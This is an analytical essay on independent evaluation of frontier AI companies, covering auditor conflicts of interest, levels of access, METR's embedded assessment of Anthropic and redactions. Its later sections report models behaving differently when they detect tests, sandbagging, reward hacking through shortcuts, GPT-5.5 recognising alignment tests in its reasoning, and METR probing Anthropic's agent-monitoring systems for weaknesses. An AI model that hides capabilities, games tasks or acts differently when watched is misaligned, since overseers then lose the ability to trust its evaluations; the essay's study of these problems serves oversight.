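They averaged the gaps separately for water pollutants and air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. An auditor whose readings matched the backchecks exactly would score zero.

Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also ran backchecks that the auditors did not expect at a sample of plants under the old rules. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would satisfy the law without looking suspiciously good. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

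About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which had the most to fear from an honest report.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 active audit firms worked under both sets of rules. When the researchers compared each auditor's work under the two sets, they found that the same firms still reported more truthfully under the new rules, which gave them less reason to misreport. So the new rules did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

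The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee achieves little if a plant can pay the auditor more to lie and nobody checks. Backchecks are weak if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient still win business. Random assignment does not help if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

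### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. But the conflict of interest seems general, since it arises whenever an assessor wants to be hired again. Gujarat had certificates, rotation rules and the threat of striking auditors off, yet more than a quarter of the audits still gave a false pass. This is a reason to be sceptical of such measures as substitutes for changing who hires and pays the assessor.

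The remedies used in pollution auditing are harder to apply to AI. A backcheck works for pollution because a second team can measure the same outlet with the same instrument ten days later and expect roughly the same number. No instrument measures the risk that a model will deceive its developers. If two evaluators disagree about that risk, one may be biased, or both may be making honest judgements from weak evidence. Paying evaluators to agree with a second opinion could teach them to guess what the second evaluator will think.

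Some parts of an AI assessment can be checked, however. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first evaluator's tests, or confirm that a company's safety filters were on wherever the report says they were. These checks would catch carelessness as well as bias, and I see no technical reason why companies and evaluators could not start doing them now.

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of assessors with similar skills. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all certified to do much the same job. In frontier AI, choosing at random between a biosecurity laboratory and a group that specialises in misalignment would often pick the wrong one. A public body could instead choose the assessor, or the company could be required to accept one from a short list it did not write. Either approach would keep the main benefit of random assignment, which is that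 the company cannot reward leniency with the next contract.

The largest difference is the regulator. Gujarat's regulator could fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity, and it often acted when it had evidence of a violation. The fall in pollution presumably depended on this enforcement. More honest reports about AI companies would inform the public, but there is less reason to expect the companies to change if no one has the power to act on those reports.

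### The conditions evaluators have asked for

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. The chief executives of several AI companies had just called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The signatories, who included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, welcomed the idea and set five conditions for taking it seriously:

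1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. At a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with company staff.
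3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and to publish their evidence. Companies may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including through the courts, and evaluators should have funding they can count on after reaching such conclusions.
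5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Sensitive customer data can be an exception.

The ban on other business addresses an old problem in accounting. A firm that earns more from advising a client than from auditing it has a strong reason to keep the client happy, and US law already restricts what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit. The same concern applies to any consulting firm that evaluates an AI company while helping its own customers use that company's models.

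The signatories cite the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to turn such conditions into agreed terms. Its early adopters include SecureBio; METR, in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026; and Transluce, a research organisation that used it for an evaluation concerning mental health. A common standard saves a small evaluator from negotiating every clause alone with a much larger company. It also lets readers ask which standard terms an engagement lacked.

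The one large gap in the five conditions, compared with the Gujarat reforms, is that companies still choose their evaluators. The signatories do not ask for random assignment or for a public body to choose. They do ask for secure funding, which could serve some of the purpose of a central pool, and for several evaluators, which is the nearest thing to a backcheck. Those evaluators check one another only if they examine the same safeguards, so that readers can see when one is consistently more generous, and not if one covers biology and another misalignment.

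Many of the signatories run or work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they stand to gain if companies adopt their proposal. They did acknowledge its limits. They called for someone to codify and enforce conditions like these, and wrote that embedded evaluation should add to other kinds of external oversight, not replace them.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR meets some of the conditions better than others. METR has employee-like access and publishes its results, and Anthropic is working with more than one evaluator. But in November Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the signatories would allow. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That might well count as protecting intellectual property, or even public safety, but the right to redact was so broad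 that Anthropic did not have to show this.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving evaluators such as METR ongoing access, citing the precedent of supervisors who work inside banks alongside employees. Gyges (2026) concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check.

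Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, as would one whose boss had a similar history with the client's management.

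Gyges next criticises METR's funding. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. Gyges estimates that these tokens are worth millions of dollars. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but concedes there is no proof.

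METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. It cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Having this many donors makes it less likely that any one of them could dictate a conclusion. I find the chain through RAND weak evidence of influence, because it assumes that several people acted on a wish nobody has shown they had.

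The free tokens METR receives are harder to dismiss as a threat to its independence. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so it would be odd to charge METR for that use. But METR also uses the tokens for research and engineering, and describes the amount as significant. Anthropic's definition rules out an evaluator that depends on Anthropic operationally. It would be easier to judge whether METR does if it published how many tokens it gets from each company and how it would manage without them.

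METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge that it is soft. In a trial run in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR has since disagreed publicly with Anthropic about whether its models may already have crossed a warning threshold. An organisation that wanted only to please its hosts would probably have done neither. However, Anthropic had invited this scrutiny, and the criticism could do it little harm. A much better test would be a finding that forced Anthropic to cancel a release, which METR has not yet had to publish.

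Gyges also objects that METR has no authority. A bank cannot turn away its supervisor, who works for the government, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff know this. METR said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it never meant to present itself as an auditor, so the objection counts more against Amodei's comparison with banking than against METR. The access still has some value, because METR can tell the public things that only Anthropic would otherwise know.

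*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too closely tied to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for their links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and in which many people worry about catastrophe from AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

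The two complaints point to opposite biases. Having friends at a company might make an evaluator too lenient, while being convinced that AI could end in disaster might make the same evaluator too harsh. These biases won't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still be too trusting of a company whose staff share that worry.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to judging what models can do. This explains why the ties exist and why excluding everyone who has them would rule out many qualified assessors. Evaluators should still address these ties in particular cases. They can keep staff from assessing a spouse's employer, just as Apollo keeps staff from assessing companies in which they have a financial interest.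 Long assignments also create new friendships, and Charnock et al. suggest that co-workers who are not embedded at the company periodically review the findings.

The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Curi mentions contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI for clients and has an interest in keeping them. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models. Competitors would have little reason to be lenient, but they could gain by exaggerating faults and by using the review to learn about their rivals' work. If every available assessor has a conflict of interest, it becomes more important to publish the evidence as well as the verdict, as Cotra recommends, so that people with different interests can check it.

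In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in the online law and policy journal *Just Security*, Aswad (2026) raised "inconvenient questions" about whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic's best answer is that it cannot safely publish everything relevant to its safety work, and that outsiders with deep access can at least narrow the gap between what the company knows and what everyone else knows. That is a good reason to give evaluators access, but oversight would also require someone to act on what they learn. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or a similar body, and to the government if that fails.

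A law can stop a company from ending outside assessment, and several US bills would go further and have governments license the assessors. But requiring an assessment doesn't guarantee that the assessor is independent. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have a third party audit their compliance every year, but it leaves the hiring to the developer. Gujarat's plants also hired the auditors for their mandatory yearly audits.

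## What outside assessors are allowed to see and publish

An assessor with no conflicts of interest can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company shows it too little. Companies have good reasons to withhold some records, because the ones that would settle a safety question may also help a thief, a competitor or somebody who wants to build a weapon. Even an assessor who sees those records may not be free to publish them, so the public may learn the assessor's conclusion but see little of the evidence for it.

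### How far into the model an assessor can look

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) for a task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The paper describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an assessor sends the model queries and sees only its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the logits (the raw scores from which the model picks each next word) or the activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). White-box access covers the weights, the architecture, the training data and the development documents.

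Black-box access is often enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, since one clear success settles the matter. It is much weaker evidence that a model will not do something. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request with probability p each time. The chance that an assessor sees at least one such answer in n attempts is:

chance of seeing it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer to a request, an assessor who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing one, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. If users made the same request a million times, they would get about 100 dangerous answers.

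An assessor who can see a model's logits can calculate the probability of a dangerous answer without waiting for the model to produce it. Suppose the answer is three words long, and the model gives those words probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2% in turn. The probability of the whole answer is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. But the calculation covers only a wording that the assessor thought of in advance, and the model may have many other ways to say the same thing.

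Access to a model's activations can help an assessor check whether the model is behaving well because it has detected a test. The assessor can look for an internal signal that tends to appear when a model detects one. An assessor who can also change the activations can suppress that signal and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such signals, so this evidence needs cautious interpretation.

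With access to the weights, an assessor can train the model further. A little training on a dangerous task may bring out an ability that the model was hiding or that ordinary prompts failed to reach. It also shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Instead of handing over a copy, the company can run the training on its own machines to the assessor's instructions, but the assessor then has to trust that the company followed them.

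These levels describe how deeply an assessor can examine a model, not how dangerous the access is. Anthropic's weapons experts mostly typed questions into a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards. That is black-box access, but a careless or malicious tester could do far more harm with it than with access to a weak model's activations.

### Looking at the company

To find many of the failures in earlier sections, an assessor needs access to the company's records, its staff or a place inside the company, because the failures were not visible in a model. For example, no number of queries to Claude would have shown that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractor platforms.

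| Access | A question it can help answer | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released product | Do the safeguards stop known kinds of misuse? | New ways around the safeguards |
| Queries to a version without safeguards | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Hazardous information, and secrecy about unreleased models |
| Logits and activations | How likely is a rare answer, and does the model act differently in tests? | Details that make the model easier to copy |
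| Weights | What could somebody do with the model after more training? | The model itself |
| Training data and records | Did the company train the model on the test questions? | Trade secrets and personal data |
| Staff interviews | Do people follow the written procedures? | Unannounced plans, and the trust of the staff |
| Embedded work | Does the company keep its commitments between releases? | Potentially all of these, for as long as the access lasts |

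Without training records, an assessor cannot tell how far to trust a model's test scores or written reasoning. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. If the company rewarded the model for written reasoning that looks harmless, that reasoning is poor evidence that the model is safe.

Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as a warning that a manager dismissed. But staff may hold back if they think their manager will learn what they said, and people who believe in their employer can be sincerely mistaken about it.

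Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk to employees directly. An embedded evaluator could also study an unreleased model, such as Anthropic's Model 2, while staff were using it.

### The risks of letting people in

Hurel and her co-authors sort the security risks of outside access into seven categories: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, jailbreaks that bypass safety measures, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence. For example, someone unauthorised may obtain an assessor's password (credential compromise), or an account may keep working after the assessment ends (access persistence). Someone might also rebuild a model's abilities without access to its weights, for instance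 by training another model on its answers (capability reconstruction). They treat weaponisation as a possible result of these failures rather than a separate category.

The Access–Risk Matrix sets the seven risk categories against six types of access, which range from simple queries to model internals, training data, evaluation data and computing infrastructure. It gives an indicative severity for each access-related risk, and is meant to replace a general argument about openness and secrecy with a series of smaller questions. For example, if an assessor needs to train a model further, a company worried about theft can keep the weights on its own machines. That does little to protect against a stolen password, which calls for a different control, such as a login that expires when the work ends.

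Hurel and colleagues divide the possible controls into technical, procedural and contractual measures, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each. The controls follow ordinary security principles. Assessors should get only the access they need, for no longer than they need it, and everyone should plan as if an attacker will get in somewhere.

The ratings rest on expert judgement because there are too few public records of attacks on AI evaluators to calculate them from data. The paper drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier companies, and on three workshops between October and December 2025. Google, which would have to grant access under any such scheme, supported the project. The task force left out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and assessments by regulators or law enforcement.

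The matrix also rates only the risks of giving an assessor access, and leaves out the dangers an assessor would miss if the company refused. A security team that used only the matrix would always find a reason to grant less access. To use it sensibly, a company would have to weigh each rating against the question the access is meant to help answer.

Attackers target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March somebody stole one of its keys to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information in either incident. But it described both as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

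METR also restricts what its own staff know by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company built it, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits the damage one careless or dishonest person could do, but it also means fewer colleagues can check the work.

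The case for giving an evaluator deeper access therefore depends partly on its security, and a small non-profit may struggle to match the defences of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But excluding evaluators does not by itself keep a company's secrets safe. In April, for example, Anthropic's own contractors obtained a key to models outside their assigned work.

### Four levels of assurance

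A reader who learns that an outside organisation has "audited" an AI company needs to know how much the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit can support.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At higher levels, they make fewer assumptions and examine more of the company. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

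| Level | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, and a recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers, with more non-public information and less reliance on company statements |
| AAL-3 | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |
| AAL-4 | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |

The top level is out of reach because, to rule out deception, an auditor would have to know that the model under test is the one the company actually runs, that the logs are complete, and that there is no other training run in an undisclosed data centre. An auditor cannot establish any of these just by using an employee's laptop and having the staff's cooperation. Even a senior employee might not be able to confirm all three.

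The levels also correct for what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which is testing one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. A model can pass every test while the company stores its weights carelessly. Deep access to the wrong part of a company therefore gives little assurance. For example, an auditor who can read the weights but not the security logs could miss the main danger.

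The paper suggests that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems might also summarise or analyse information that the company will not hand over directly. This could work well for counting how often a filter failed, but it would work less well if the system were one of the models under assessment, as when Mythos 5 reviewed Anthropic's August risk report.

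An audit's findings also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks. Brundage's group wants auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. The group also wants companies to give the full report to their boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, even when the public gets a redacted version.

### METR reads Anthropic's reports

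METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 shows what an evaluator gains as its access grows. For much of the year, METR reviewed the company's own documents. In March, METR (2026) published a review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, after Anthropic shared an unredacted version with METR.

The next review, by METR (2026) in May, covered the section of Anthropic's February risk report which argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through the automation of research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence for it was inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor, and that people are generally bad at answering such questions. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing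 answer as a "no".

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. The documents were enough for an outsider to find a counting error and a weak argument, but not to determine whether the conclusion was true.

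METR's review of 20 October, which Anthropic could have vetoed, examined the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. It too relied on a document, using only the internal version of that report. Readers could compare the review with much of what Anthropic had published, but they could not check whether the internal report described the company accurately, and METR was little better able to do so.

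Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the AI agents in use inside the four companies and the risk that those agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR was able to say that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise, but it could not say this about its next major assessment.

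### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

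Besides METR, the programme included Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, announced in September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models had broken into.

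METR's first long assessment inside Anthropic started before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's work. METR held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

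The question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR called its access unprecedented and listed what the company had provided:

- measurements from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and from reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards
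- the computing power that went into training in each domain
- benchmark scores for internal models
- the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work
- forecasts for a future model

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR also saw staffing data and employee surveys. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. For instance, METR could analyse an unreleased model's scores but was not free to run any test it wanted on that model.

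The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen in two periods:

speed-up = rise per year since October 2025 ÷ rise per year from March 2024 to October 2025

The estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic's models made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

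The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made different choices in the analysis, and that it fell to 1.4, which is outside the interval, when METR included models from all developers. METR said the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. A confidence interval of this kind accounts for noise in the data under one method of analysis, but not for the chance that another method would have been better.

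Taking this into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement covers well-specified tasks (those with a clear right answer), and Lorica notes that it is unclear how well it carries over to messier real-world work. The news agency AP (2026) reported more simply that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

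The benchmark data cannot show what caused the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was much less sure about late 2025, when other factors probably played a larger part. If the figure of 80% is right, AI by itself would account for a speed-up of about 1.7:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

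Inside access seems to have changed the conclusion. The commentator Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models' scores make that argument hard to sustain. By his reckoning, they raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. He also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the data apparently changed their minds.

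An earlier attempt shows what an outsider could estimate without such data. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that each line was worth as much as before, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. The calculation also measured researchers' output, which can double without the models improving twice as fast. The speed of progress may depend on computing power, or on experiments that take weeks to run however quickly somebody writes the code.

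### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had already reported in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company expects automated research to start becoming a problem once the speed doubles. METR had access to a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the two.

| Account | How much faster? |
|---|---|
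| Anthropic's public report | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's private report | Slightly below 2, more likely too high than too low, but "plausible" that the true figure was above 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97, on one of Anthropic's leading indicators |

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's best estimate was 1.97, so the public statement was accurate as a report of that estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it.

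Suppose one company's best estimate is that AI speeds up its research by a factor of 1.95, and another's is 1.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the first company has about a 40% chance of really being above 2, and the second has a chance of far less than 1%. Both could still write that AI had not yet doubled the speed of their research, and a reader could not tell them apart.

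In Anthropic's defence, METR's later figures do not show that it was wrong to think its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The 1.9 includes the effects of causes other than AI. METR's data also ran into October, while the August report covered models only up to mid-July. In its review of that report, METR said only that those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold.

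Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a personal comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety framework, the company seemed to her to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Anthropic says it keeps some information private, such as details about computing power and training, because malicious actors could use it or because it is commercially sensitive. That reasoning justifies withholding a chart of training runs. It is harder to justify withholding a sentence admitting that the true figure might be above 2. Competitors would have learned very little from that sentence about how to build a better model, but the public would have learned that Anthropic was unsure whether it had reached the point it was watching for.

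METR could not have pointed out the difference without access to the private version. It needed only permission to read both versions and describe how they differed, not a laboratory or a copy of the weights.

### What Anthropic removed

In its November assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to avoid helping other AI developers speed up.

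This is a better reason than it may sound. If AI is already speeding up AI research, a detailed account of how Anthropic does it could help competitors do the same, which would increase the risk that METR was there to assess. But nearly everything informative about the pace of AI research would help a competitor somehow, so the reason gives little guidance about how much to withhold, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in applying it broadly.

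METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it had described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But it added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

According to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks was among the material missing from the published assessment. METR found no obvious bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or good ideas, that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important finding for anyone deciding how urgently to act, but outsiders cannot examine the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the published one, which centres on benchmarks.

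He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to read it. This makes the redactions matter more. Readers could reasonably have taken METR's word for what clear evidence showed, but other experts might read ambiguous evidence differently, and they would need to see it to say so. Even METR's staff were not unanimous, since Brinsa writes that "most" of those who worked on the assessment judged that progress was about twice as fast.

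The right to redact evidence is narrower than a veto, so METR could still publish its conclusion that Anthropic was probably moving twice as fast as before, which Anthropic had not said so plainly itself. But the redactions made the report less persuasive. Readers who already trusted METR could accept its conclusion, while those who doubted METR, whether because of its friendships with Anthropic's staff or its worries about AI, found little in the public version to change their minds.

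More people could see the redacted evidence without it being made public. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted reports to regulators, who would have no reason to pass METR's findings to a competitor. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic could also set an end date for each redaction. A training method that gives it an advantage in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, and METR could then publish much of what it had to leave out.

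### Why access is not yet evidence

In September 2026, soon after AI companies had promised to let evaluators in, the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, published an article on how to make the results useful. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) gives its answer to anyone who thinks the promise is enough. Access lets an assessor look. What the assessor finds is evidence for a safety claim only if it would probably have looked different had the claim been false. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

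strength = chance of this finding if the claim is true ÷ chance of this finding if it is false

Suppose a company claims that its safety filters run on all its traffic, but they are off for 5% of it. An assessor who checks 100 requests picked at random has a 0.6% chance of missing the gap, because 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. Finding that all 100 requests passed through the filters is therefore about 170 times as likely if the claim is true as if the filters are off for 5% of traffic.

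Suppose instead that the company picks the 100 requests and takes them all from its main product, where the filters work. The assessor gets the same clean result from the same number of records. But the result would have been clean whether or not the claim was true, so the ratio is 1 and the assessor has learned nothing about the claim. The company could do this without meaning to mislead anyone. Anthropic's staff did not know that the filters were off on the contractor platforms, and they might have drawn the sample from the main product because it was the obvious place to look.

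The staff survey in Anthropic's February report had a similar weakness. METR could read the results but thought they gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because staff might have answered similarly whether the risk was high or low. Fifteen interviews in the autumn could have the same problem if everybody at the company shares a mistaken belief. METR's benchmark analysis is stronger in this respect, since the scores could easily have shown no acceleration, but it still depends on Anthropic having supplied all the scores.

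Evaluators can learn more from the same access if they choose their own samples and write down beforehand what result would change their minds. They also need to be able to show that they did so. Each evaluator currently has to negotiate this because, as Anthropic acknowledged when it announced its work with Accenture, no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic could start with the bottleneck analysis it removed from METR's assessment. It already works with other evaluators, and one with the right expertise could read that analysis under the same confidentiality terms and publish whether it agrees.

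## Who has the skill and staff to assess frontier models

Two assessors with the same access to a model can reach opposite conclusions because one is better at getting the model to perform well. A model that fails a test of hacking ability may be unable to hack, or it may have run out of budget, lost track of its work or refused the task. To tell these causes apart, an assessor needs engineers, subject experts, computing power and money, and few organisations have all of them.

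### How a weak test makes a capable model look safe

Frontier models increasingly work as agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. To test an agent, an assessor needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps track of what it has done and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated hacking exercises when its harness used compaction, a method of preserving relevant information during a long run. An assessor who leaves out compaction tests a weaker system than an attacker could build.

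Test results also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, raised the limit in its hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so even that test gave only a lower bound on what the models could do.

OpenAI suggests that assessors also consider the expected cost of a success, where they can measure success over repeated attempts:

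expected cost of one success = cost of an attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 2% of its attempts, and each attempt costs $50. Despite the low success rate, an attacker who can keep trying would pay only about $2,500 per break-in. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts, so this estimate is most accurate for attacks whose failures are likely to go unnoticed.

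Other problems can make a model look either less or more capable than it is.

| Problem | Usual effect on the score | What helps to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak harness or small budget | Too low | Engineers, and money for computing power |
| The model refuses the task | Too low | A version without safeguards, or a count of refusals |
| Sandbagging | Too low | Records of the model's reasoning |
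| Broken tasks that nobody could solve | Too low | Experts who check the tasks themselves |
| Contamination (the model has seen the answers) | Too high | New or private tasks |
| Reward hacking (the model scores through a shortcut) | Too high | People who read what the model did |

METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows how much reading the runs can change a result. The first results suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes relied on shortcuts, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. An assessor without staff to read the runs would have published a figure about twice as high.

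Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when it had reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison runs. Apollo would have missed these signs if it had seen only the answers. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to such reasoning since GPT-5.

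A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be testing it. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI laboratory. Older models' reasoning sometimes included references to recognising the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. Assessors therefore cannot rely on the reasoning to tell whether a model has recognised them.

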